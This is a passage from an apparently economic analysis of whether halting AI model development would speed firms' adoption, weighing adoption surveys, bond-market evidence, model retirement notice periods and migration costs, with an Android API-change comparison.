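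Yotzov and colleagues define AI to include robots, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of machine learning as well as language models, which helps explain why their figure is so far above the Census Bureau's 18%. Only 41% of the firms used language models to generate text. A factory that inspects parts with image-recognition software counts as an AI user even if it is waiting for a better language model before automating its paperwork.

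### Users who may still be waiting

Many firms that already use AI have done very little to integrate it. In Smith's figures, 63% of North Carolina's AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support it. Only 16% had developed new workflows, and 16% had trained current staff. Nationally, 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

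Executives in the four-country survey reported similarly light use of AI, averaging 1.5 hours a week, and 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They could be counting on better models or on getting more out of the ones they have.

Firms that already use AI could still be waiting to make larger investments in it. The insurer's staff might use a chatbot to draft letters, so the Census Bureau would count the company as a user even if it was putting off the million-dollar claims system until the next model. A survey of non-users would miss that decision, which is the one a halt would affect most.

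Individual workers have moved faster than firms. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, cites research in which 43% of US workers reported using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. The gap suggests that AI spreads quickly where it needs no integration. It doesn't show that firms are delaying integration to wait for the next model, because integration is difficult and expensive even for firms that expect no new model.

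A lack of preparation explains at least some of the delay. The UK government found that only a third of businesses planning to use AI felt ready to implement it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies' adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organizations, was associated with larger firm size and earlier investment in organization, innovation and software. Firms without those assets can't build them quickly, but a halt would give them time to catch up.

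Unfinished pilot projects don't prove that a firm is waiting, either. Pilots can be a sign of indecision, as Tewari points out, but they can also teach a firm skills it will need later. An outsider who sees only that the firm hasn't fully deployed AI can't tell which is happening.

### Investment after ChatGPT

Financial data avoid some of the problems with surveys because they record what firms did. The most relevant study is *Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 paper by Gandhi, Kedia and three colleagues. According to Tewari, it finds that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The paper attributes the cut to uncertainty about what AI would mean for these firms, which made waiting valuable. Tewari also cites a 2025 paper by Yue and Zhou on AI investment, exposure to uncertainty and firms' market value as further evidence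 that uncertainty can hold back investment that a firm can't undo.

The finding fits the insurer's behavior, but uncertainty about AI covers much more than the quality of the next model. In early 2023, a firm might have wondered whether ChatGPT was useful, whether customers would accept it, or whether a competitor would use it to charge less. The firm might also have cut investment in offices or older software because AI could make them unnecessary, which would not be a reason to delay adopting AI.

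A related paper by an overlapping team looks more closely at what the uncertainty was about. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the bonds of US companies outside finance from 2021 to 2024. They scored each company by how many of its workers had jobs with tasks that generative AI could affect, then compared how borrowing costs changed at high-scoring and low-scoring companies after ChatGPT's release.

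Borrowing costs rose more at the exposed companies. For each standard deviation of exposure, the gap between a company's bond yield and the yield on US government debt widened by nearly 8 basis points, or 0.08 percentage points. With tighter controls for events affecting all bonds in a given month, it widened by about 6. The average gap was about 149 basis points, so lenders saw only a modest extra risk. The same companies' share values rose. Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that shareholders gain if a reorganization around AI succeeds, while lenders mostly share in the losses if it fails.

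In their explanation, firms and investors did not know what adoption would cost, how likely it was to succeed, or how it would change competition. A halt would remove one source of doubt by holding the quality of the models on sale constant, but the insurer would still not know whether its own reorganization would work.

Prices for insurance against default support that reading. The cost of insuring exposed companies' debt for one or three years rose clearly, but the cost of insuring it for five years or longer showed no statistically clear rise. Gandhi and colleagues think investors expected the uncertainty to fade as firms learned about the costs and results of adoption. Firms would keep learning about both during a halt.

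They also looked at five releases: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2, Gemini and GPT-4o, the last in May 2024. Each additional release was associated with a further widening of 1.6 to 2.7 basis points per standard deviation of exposure. This result doesn't rule out that lenders were worried about later models. Lenders mainly worried about how good the next model would be might have been reassured once it came out, but each release also made further improvement more believable. A steady drift in exposed companies' borrowing costs would also look much the same, because the count of releases only goes up over time.

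Gandhi and colleagues also mention a companion paper's finding that exposed firms cut their net borrowing substantially after ChatGPT's release. These firms may have postponed projects, or they may have borrowed less because lenders were charging them more.

More recent investment data point in the opposite direction. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured each firm's exposure to AI in September 2025 by its "AI beta", then compared firms' later spending on buildings, equipment and other capital. Capital spending was about 9.6% higher for each standard deviation of AI exposure, after controlling for the previous year's spending. Research and development spending had no clear relationship with AI exposure once the study added controls.

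Both findings may be right, because they cover different years and measure exposure differently. Firms may have held back in 2023 and started investing once they understood the technology better. If so, they stopped waiting without a halt, while models were still improving quickly. But in finance, a beta usually measures how closely a share price moves with something else, so a company that sells equipment to AI developers could have a high AI beta as easily as one that uses AI in its own work. The sellers' spending would not show whether their customers are waiting.

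Capital spending is also an incomplete measure of adoption. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives and found that more than half of firms had already invested in AI. The resulting productivity gains did not come mainly from giving workers more capital. Much of the insurer's integration cost would come from testing, training and redesigning jobs, all of which a firm could postpone without changing its capital budget much.

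### Adoption before and after new models

If firms are waiting for the next model, adoption should slow before an expected release and jump after it. The slowdown is better evidence of waiting than the jump, because firms that had no use for the old model would also adopt the new one. Those firms weren't going to buy the old model anyway, so the slowdown would come only from firms that could have used it but put off buying.

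The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI use since September 2023, but its results are too coarse to show such a dip. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) reviewed this series and two others in a note that Gowder summarizes. The share of firms using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to about 9.6%.

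| Period | US firms using AI, old question | Average rise per month | Some releases in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2024 | 3.7% to 5.4% | 0.3 points | Gemini |
| February to September 2024 | 5.4% to about 5.7% | Under 0.1 points | GPT-4o |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | About 5.7% to about 9.6% | 0.3 points | DeepSeek R1, Claude 4, GPT-5 |

There is no consistent pattern between model releases and adoption. Adoption nearly stalled in the middle of 2024, even though OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, and then grew quickly in a year of frequent releases. But Gowder notes that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 and Anthropic released Claude 4. The figures don't show whether firms were waiting, because firms may have paused in mid-2024 either because they expected something better or because GPT-4o failed to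 impress them.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month, so comparing adoption before and after the releases can't separate any effect of those models from the effect of the new wording.

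AI use, as measured by the new question, has grown slowly. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the winter survey, 18% of firms with one to four employees and 31% of those with at least 250 used AI. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows that by 9 August, use ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, a gain of a few points in about half a year.

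Adoption rose faster among British firms under the broader definition. In the UK part of the four-country survey, the share using at least one kind of AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. Executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Adoption grew despite rapid progress, but it might have grown faster if buyers had expected the models to stay as they were. Frontier models have come out without a long gap since ChatGPT's release, so there is no pause to compare this period with.

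Another way to check for waiting is to compare firms' plans with what they later did. If firms kept postponing adoption each time they heard about a better model, actual use would keep falling short of what they had predicted six months earlier. In the months to February 2024, firms' plans implied that about 6.6% would be using AI by early autumn, and about 5.7% were. In December 2025, their plans implied 21% within six months, and use was still at or below 20% in early May. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) nonetheless concludes that firms are probably following through on their intentions. The shortfalls are about a percentage point, which could reflect repeated postponement or the usual delays in software projects.

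As new models come out, prices also fall, vendors spend more on winning customers, and managers hear more about AI from one another. Large, well-organized firms adopt first regardless of the release schedule. Integration also takes time, so a system that a firm starts using today may result from a decision it made two models earlier. Because releases are only weeks or months apart, it is hard to match a rise in adoption to any one release.

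Payment records would at least avoid the problem of survey wording. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracks payments for more than 500 AI tools by 4.6 million small firms from 2019 to 2025. Its count of current users would be better to compare with release dates than its count of adopters, which can't fall because it includes every firm that has ever paid for AI. But these records leave out free tools and AI built into other software. They also mainly cover purchases that firms have least reason to delay, since a small business can cancel one subscription and start another at little cost.

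Tewari's theory implies that when firms come to expect faster progress, those that can easily swap models should become more willing to deploy now, while those that would have to rebuild their systems should become more inclined to run pilots or wait. The difference between the two groups would be better evidence than the overall adoption rate, because general economic conditions and publicity about AI would affect both groups. Measuring the difference would require records of individual projects over several years, including how each system was built and when it moved from pilot to full use.

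### Camcorders, circuit boards and tractors

Economists have studied the effect of expected improvement more thoroughly in older technologies. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Marc Rysman's 2012 paper, *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, estimated demand for digital camcorders, which were getting better and cheaper every year, using a model in which buyers could anticipate future products. When prices changed temporarily across the industry, demand responded about 25% less over a year than over a month, because some buyers had only changed the date of their purchase. So people time their purchases of improving products. But households have no integration costs to lose, and the result measures the response to prices, so it gives little idea of how long an insurer would wait for a better model.

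The circuit board makers in Weiss's 1994 study, discussed earlier, are a closer match, because uncertainty about technical progress deterred them from adopting a new manufacturing process. They are the clearest example of the behavior that a halt might end.

Tractors suggest a different explanation for slow adoption. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that a model without the obstacles many economists had assumed could account for the slow spread of tractors on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Early tractors were not worth buying on many farms, but they became worthwhile on more farms as they improved and farm wages rose. On this account, halting their development in 1920 would have left more farms using horses for longer. Similarly, AI may not yet be worth adopting for the firms that call it immature, or for some of the much larger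 number that see no use for it.

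## Measuring what it costs when models are replaced

A firm that adopts a model now will have to pay to migrate when the provider retires it. A halt might end these migrations, but that would speed up adoption only if their cost currently deters firms from adopting.

### From announcement to shutdown

A retirement starts with an announcement, called deprecation. The provider emails customers who use the model, publishes a shutdown date and usually recommends a successor. The model keeps working until that date. After that, the insurer's software would receive a "not found" error from Anthropic's service instead of a reading of the claim, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google's cloud service typically returns the same error. A firm can't keep running a hosted model after its maker drops it, as it can with old office software, because the weights are on the provider's servers.

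Minimum notice varies a lot between providers.

| Provider | Main models | Preview models | A recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months (three for specialized and image models) | Can be as short as two weeks | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate rule | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | Earliest possible date at release, exact date later | Two weeks | Imagen 4: nine weeks |

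The OpenAI and Anthropic rules come from the companies' own documentation. The Google rules come from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software developers respond to retirements. The Imagen dates come from a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

OpenAI hasn't always kept to its rule on notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that it gave no reason in this case. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

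Many firms reach a model through another company, which may set different retirement dates. An answer on Microsoft Learn lists 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for some GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's cloud and 1 October for others. When OpenAI retired several GPT-4 versions in March 2026, the automation platform Make switched its customers' workflows to GPT-4.1 and told them they didn't need to do anything, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. But when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June, workflows that used them were due to fail until the customer chose another model, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Automatic switching prevents an outage, but it moves the customer's work to a model the customer has never tested. Google announced automatic routing for some of its models in December 2026, according to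 Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI announced what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice to date on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 23 October, giving customers the full six months. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted eleven base models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, and six groups of fine-tuned models. One of the eleven had already stopped working in March, according to a developer in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

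OpenAI retired the listed models on the planned date. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that they were gone and that any software still calling them had to change. Batista gives no count of failed applications, and Kim stopped collecting data in September, so neither shows how much software broke.

Owners of fine-tuned models had the most to lose. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service too, and existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Eight days later, it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Digital Matters notes that customers will then have no OpenAI base model to retrain on. If the insurer had fine-tuned one of these models on its past claims, it could not repeat the training on the successor. It would have to get the same results through better instructions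 or fine-tune another company's model.

### How often firms have to move

Providers release models much more often than they retire them. Anthropic sets the earliest retirement dates for its current models a year after release, so those dates imply twelve release days between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or about one every 25 days. endoflife.date's *openai api models* lists eight OpenAI releases between 29 September and 19 November, including image and voice models.

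A customer can ignore nearly all of these because it has to migrate only when its own model is retired. Judging by the dates in their names, the 2025 Claude models that Anthropic has retired or scheduled for retirement last 12 to 15 months. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted more than three years before OpenAI retired it in October. Kim cites trackers that put current lifetimes at 6 to 12 months, which looks too short for the main models.

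A firm gets a model's full lifetime only if it adopts the model at release. A firm that built on GPT-5 in June 2026, just before OpenAI announced the model's retirement, had six months before it needed to migrate. Slow adopters who choose an established model may therefore have to migrate sooner than those who choose the newest one.

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones on its servers. A training halt would largely remove that reason, although a provider might still drop a model that few customers used.

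### What a migration involves

Changing the model's name in the code takes minutes. Most of the work is finding out whether the new model does the job as well as the old one, and fixing what it does worse.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration at Verint Systems, which sells customer-service software. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models. About every 12 months, a model it uses has been retired, affecting every product built on that model. The system in the study answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire.

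Verint's procedure has six steps:

1. List the models that have passed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce answers in the format the software needs.
3. Count how often each remaining model says it doesn't know, and compare its accuracy with the old model's.
4. Drop any that are less accurate, slower or much more likely to decline to answer.
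5. Check the style of the answers and, if necessary, adjust the prompt (the written instructions that the software sends with each question).
6. Choose a set of models that covers every region and type of file.

Eleven models reached the second step. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models failed it because they couldn't keep to the required format. To compare accuracy, Verint needed automatic graders and people to check them. Three assessors marked 146 answers by hand. Even the best automatic grader passed more than a third of the wrong answers on Verint's own test set, so the team had to correct for its errors statistically.

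Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku with two models. It chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files. Qwen gave correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's test set and 6 points more often on a public one. It was also faster and cheaper to run. So the retirement pushed Verint into an upgrade it might otherwise have put off, and the benefit offset at least some of the cost.

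The team also tried rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with an Amazon tool and with an automatic optimizer. None of these clearly improved the results, and the prompt developed for Claude worked surprisingly well. Rewriting prompts may therefore be a smaller part of migration costs than people expect, though the team tested only one system, in English, on fairly small samples. Casey and colleagues don't report the cost in money or staff time.

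Settings cause problems in other migrations. Many developers lower a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, to make them more consistent. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change this setting, so a firm that updated only the model's name would get errors. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o, costs less per token (a word or piece of a word) but by default reasons before answering. Digital Matters warns that the reasoning can raise the total cost, slow answers and break older code that relies on the model to call other software.

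### Losses that average scores hide

A firm might hope to save on testing by checking only that the successor has a higher benchmark score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how far such scores can be trusted. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the results randomly between models, and the method found essentially no false changes.

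Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, but some questions got reliably worse on each.

| Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

In the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were ignored. Someone chatting with the model might never notice such differences, but they might prevent the insurer's software from reading the answer, and the claim would then go back to a person.

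Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Reading a simple claim form is probably easier, so fewer cases should change. They also left the prompts unchanged, whereas a firm could recover some of the losses by adjusting them. But a firm can't know in advance which of its cases will get worse, and asking each test question once isn't a reliable way to find out. In an earlier study of smaller open-weight models, which Xu and Wu cite, testing each question once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

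### How developers respond to retirements

Verint planned its migration before the deadline, but most of the developers in Kim's study did not. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a project) that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

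Kim matched a commit to a retirement if its message named the retired model and used a word such as "migrate" or "replace". Kim excluded commits that moved *to* the model and those made more than 30 days before the announcement. This left 5,139 commits, and Kim used the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down to study timing.

Two researchers then independently labeled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most points, but judged only 62% of the sample to be real migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results. This raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% in the raw data to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

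Kim overstates the result by describing these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. The two researchers classed only 40% of the late migrations in their sample as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% were tidying up. Some of these projects may have stopped using the model long before. Since 82% of migrations were late, the 40% figure suggests that about a third of all migrations were late repairs, which is still a large share. Only 27% of the late migrations came within a month of shutdown.

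In about 8% of real migrations, the software had hidden the error from its users. When its model was missing, one dog-breed app identified every dog as a golden retriever.

### Whether longer notice helps

Kim's main policy finding is that developers with more notice are less likely to migrate late. After reweighting, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI, which usually gives longer notice. The table gives figures for some individual retirements, before reweighting.

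| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

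The figures for 60 days' and a year's notice differ greatly, but the one-year figure comes from a single case, the Assistants API. This was a service for building applications on OpenAI's models, not a model itself, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which Kim acknowledges may have made them plan ahead. With about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of changes were late, depending on the model, which is not clearly better than with 60 days.

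Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. The Assistants API had by far the longest notice in that calculation, so it probably strongly influences the result. Across all 13 retirements, the relationship is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance. Longer notice probably helps, but these data can't show that six months is enough.

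A retirement date may also have less effect if it is postponed. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers migrated at a nearly steady rate from February to July. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, the number of fixes in the first week was 25 times the usual level.

### How much code has to change

Kim also measured the size of each change. The figures are medians, so half of the migrations of each type were larger.

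| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 migrations. In the smaller set of migrations that the two researchers had confirmed as real, the median change was 7 lines for the simplest type and between 224 and 411 lines for the three complex types. Simple applications clearly need far smaller changes than complex ones, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

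Few developers seem to have tested their migrations thoroughly. Only 16% of migrations changed a test file, and 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests for comparing models. Most changes were small, perhaps partly because developers skipped work that a bank or an insurer could not skip so easily.

Model retirements rarely made customers leave their provider. Among migrations with a stated destination, 8% were to a different provider, and in another 16% the customer added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely than others to switch providers.

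Public code is an imperfect guide to how firms handle migrations. Many GitHub projects are hobbies or experiments whose owners lose nothing when the code stops working, so firms with paying customers are probably late less often. Firms may also spend more on each migration, because they have to test, document and approve the change. Kim found no link between a project's popularity and the timing of its migration, which suggests that late migration isn't confined to obscure projects, but popularity on GitHub doesn't show whether a business depends on the code. Commits also don't record staff hours. A six-line change could follow a week of testing, and an AI coding tool could write a 693-line change in an afternoon. At least 43% of the matched commits credited such a tool.

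### A worked example of the yearly cost

Neither study estimates the cost of a migration, so the estimates below use invented figures for staff days and integration costs, and assume that a day of staff time costs $1,000. The first system is an assistant that drafts letters from a prompt. The second is the insurer's claims reader, which is assumed to use a fine-tuned model and to need internal approval as a regulated system.

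| | Letter assistant | Fine-tuned claims reader |
|---|---|---|
| Integration cost | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Choosing a successor | 1 day | 20 days |
| Changing code, prompts and settings | 2 days | 40 days |
| Replacing the fine-tuned model | None | 60 days |
| Retesting | 3 days | 80 days |
| Approval | None | 50 days |
| Cost of one migration | $6,000 | $250,000 |
| Yearly cost if the model lasts 12 months | 6% of integration cost | 25% of integration cost |
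| Yearly cost if the model lasts 24 months | 3% of integration cost | 12.5% of integration cost |

If models last a year, a firm that plans four years ahead expects three migrations. They would add $18,000 to the cost of the letter assistant, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision about adopting it, but $750,000 to the cost of the claims reader.

The earlier waiting example included only one migration and let the insurer keep today's model for four years. If models were retired every year, the insurer would have to migrate three times in that period. Today's model earns it $500,000 a year. If the successors were no better, the insurer would earn $2 million over four years and have $250,000 left after paying for integration and the three migrations. It would therefore still adopt, unless each migration cost more than about $333,000. If the next model raised its earnings to $800,000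 a year, as in the earlier example, it could afford up to about $633,000 for each migration, so the extra earnings from better models can cover the cost of switching to them.

Only the first migration affects *when* the insurer adopts, because it would pay for the later ones even if it waited. At $250,000, the first migration costs less than the insurer would earn from today's model in a year, so it would adopt now with or without a halt. It waited in the earlier example because a migration was assumed to cost $600,000, or 60% of the integration cost. That share looks high for most systems, since a firm that changes models can usually keep its data connections, its redesigned jobs and much of its staff training. It is more plausible for a firm whose fine-tuned model has no direct replacement.

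The migration cost also determines whether a halt would leave the insurer better off. If providers stopped retiring models during the halt, the insurer would pay for no migrations and gain $1 million over four years. Without a halt, it would gain $1.15 million if each migration cost $250,000, but no more than $200,000 if each cost $600,000. The insurer would do better with a halt if each migration cost more than about $300,000, or about 30% of the integration cost. That threshold is not far above the invented figure for the claims reader, so a modest error in the assumptions would reverse the answer.

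### Whether churn deters adoption

The evidence shows that replacing models costs firms money and sometimes breaks their software, but not that firms adopt AI less as a result. The studies by Kim and by Casey and colleagues looked at people who had already built something, so they would miss a firm that decided against a claims reader because it didn't want to rebuild it every year. They would also miss a project whose owner gave up when the model shut down, since Kim could find only projects that migrated. Fewer than 1% of the matched projects carried GitHub's label for closed projects, but owners often abandon a project without adding the label.

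Developers' complaints are the closest we have to direct evidence. In the *Deprecation notice* thread, one developer said OpenAI's list made moving to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models more attractive than fine-tuning with OpenAI again. Another had already found a new supplier of synthetic speech. Both still planned to use AI, so their complaints are evidence of lost business for OpenAI, not of lower adoption. Even this kind of switching seems uncommon, given Kim's 8% figure.

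Model retirements aren't among the main reasons that non-users gave the US Census Bureau either, although a firm worried about retirements might have ticked "too expensive" or "not mature enough".

The prospect of migration is most likely to deter firms planning fine-tuned or regulated systems, because migrating these systems could cancel most of the gain from building them. These firms are a small part of Kim's sample, in which fine-tuned applications made up about 2% of migrations. They could still account for a larger share of spending, because each system costs much more to build. A better test would be to count the new AI projects that firms start after a forced migration and compare that number with the count at similar firms whose models stayed in service.

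## Judging how much a stable platform would encourage building

A firm that already uses a model can spend more to get better use out of it, which economists call complementary investment. The insurer could write a tool to catch the model's typical mistakes in reading claims, teach its staff when to overrule the model, or pay for an audit that would let it approve small claims without a human check. Much of this investment is specific to one model and loses value when another replaces it, so firms should be willing to invest more if models stay in service longer.

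Olson (2024) made a similar argument in *AI's Slowdown Is Everyone Else's Opportunity*, when press reports suggested that AI progress was levelling off. Olson expected a plateau to give companies time to redesign their work around existing models, noting that firms took years to reorganize around computers in the 1980s. The plateau never came, so nobody could test the prediction.

### What a longer model life pays for

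Suppose a project costs F dollars, earns b dollars a year and becomes useless when its model goes out of service. If the model lasts L years, the project is worth doing when bL is greater than F. To break even, the project must earn its full cost in one year if the model lasts one year, but only a third of its cost each year if the model lasts three. The projects below are hypothetical.

| Project | Cost | Yearly benefit | Gain if the model lasts one year | Gain if it lasts three years |
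|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff course | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Error-catching tool | $120,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 | $120,000 |
| Audit | $200,000 | $90,000 | −$110,000 | $70,000 |
| Assistant for complex claims | $150,000 | $40,000 | −$110,000 | −$30,000 |

A longer model life changes the decision about the tool and the audit, but not about the course, which pays for itself within a year, or the assistant, which loses money even over three years. So the overall effect on building depends on how many projects earn back between a third and all of their cost each year.

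Projects that take a long time to build gain the most from a longer model life. If the insurer starts work on the day a model comes out and needs four months to finish, it gets eight months of use from a model that lasts one year and 32 months, four times as much, from a model that lasts three.

But the table exaggerates the value of stability, because a new model rarely makes everything built around the old one useless. Suppose the insurer has to redo a share r of the work each time a model is replaced. With a new model every year, three years of use cost F(1 + 2r) instead of F. The tool is then worth building if r is below 0.5, and the audit if r is below 0.175. A halt would make the insurer build the tool only if it would otherwise have to redo more than half of it every year. (The redone work is part of the migration cost, so an overall estimate should count it only once.)

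### How much work survives a change of model

r is probably small for simple applications, judging by the short code changes in Kim's study, but work that depends on a model's exact behavior is more fragile.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how successive versions of language models judged whether a document answers a search query, with the prompts left unchanged. Major overhauls of a model could cause severe losses, while small updates within a generation could be much less disruptive. The study also compared a direct prompt with one built around a detailed rubric. After small updates, the rubric prompt lost more previously correct judgments in nearly all the model families, although it gave some protection when a major update made a model much worse. So a builder who puts more work into the prompt can end up more exposed to minor changes.

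If small updates do less damage than large ones, a moratorium with an end date could merely postpone the problem. If capability jumped when the moratorium ended, builders would have to redo more work at once than after a series of small updates.

An audit is harder to carry over, because the auditor needs to know which cases the new model will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of these errors across six benchmarks and six updates. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to an answer worked better. No sign worked everywhere, so an auditor who wanted to recheck only the risky cases would first have to find out which sign suits the task. A regulated firm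 may find it simpler to repeat most of the audit, which would put r far above 0.175.

A longer model life would therefore do most for audits, fine-tuned systems and other closely fitted work.

### Android and its apps

Smartphone software offers a test of the argument because developers build apps on a platform that someone else keeps changing. Android had 17 major releases in about four years. Apps use its features through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of functions an app can call. When Google changes an API, apps that rely on it may break.

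In *API Change and Fault Proneness* (2013), Linares-Vásquez, Bavota and colleagues identified the APIs used by each of 7,097 free Android apps, counted the changes Android's developers made to those APIs, and compared the counts with the apps' user ratings. In the last column, a class is a group of related functions.

| Average rating (out of 5) | Apps | Average changes to the APIs used | Average changes per API class |
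|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 3,843 | 27 | 13 |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 2,716 | 36 | 19 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 496 | 53 | 27 |
| 2 or below | 42 | 78 | 41 |

Low-rated apps relied on APIs that changed more than those used by high-rated apps, but the gap was large only between the highest- and lowest-rated groups. If you picked one app at random from the top group and one from the next, the lower-rated app would have the more changeable APIs only about 57% of the time. The figure is about 79% when comparing the top and bottom groups, but the bottom group has only 42 apps. Changes to the errors that an API can report had no significant relationship with ratings.

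Linares-Vásquez and colleagues don't claim that the changes caused the low ratings, and their counting method gives another reason for doubt. For each app, they counted API changes from the release of the version studied until the developer replaced that version or users stopped rating it. An app neglected for a year would collect more changes than one updated every month, and users might dislike it because of the neglect. Counting changes per class corrects for how much of Android an app uses, but not for how long its developer left it without an update.

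The effects of change are also hard to separate from those of poor quality. Android's text-to-speech feature had 93 rounds of changes, on average 13 days apart, and more than 200 users complained about it in reviews of apps that relied on it. Developers probably struggled to keep up. But 69 of the changes to individual functions were bug fixes, so the feature might have annoyed users even if Google had not changed it. Users also complained that parts of CNN's tablet app turned invisible. The likely cause was a fault in Android that an Android developer fixed on 3 July 2012, so freezing Android in June would have left the fault in place.

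Bavota, Linares-Vasquez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of API Change- and Fault-Proneness on the User Ratings*, later surveyed 45 professional Android developers. Most reported seeing a direct relationship between problems with APIs and their apps' ratings. This makes a causal link more plausible, though developers have a reason to blame the platform for bad reviews.

None of this evidence measures how many apps people choose to build. Android's history on that question goes against the stability argument, because the platform had more than 850,000 apps by 2013 despite all the changes. The growing number of phone owners evidently mattered more to developers than having to update their code, although a more stable Android might have attracted even more developers.

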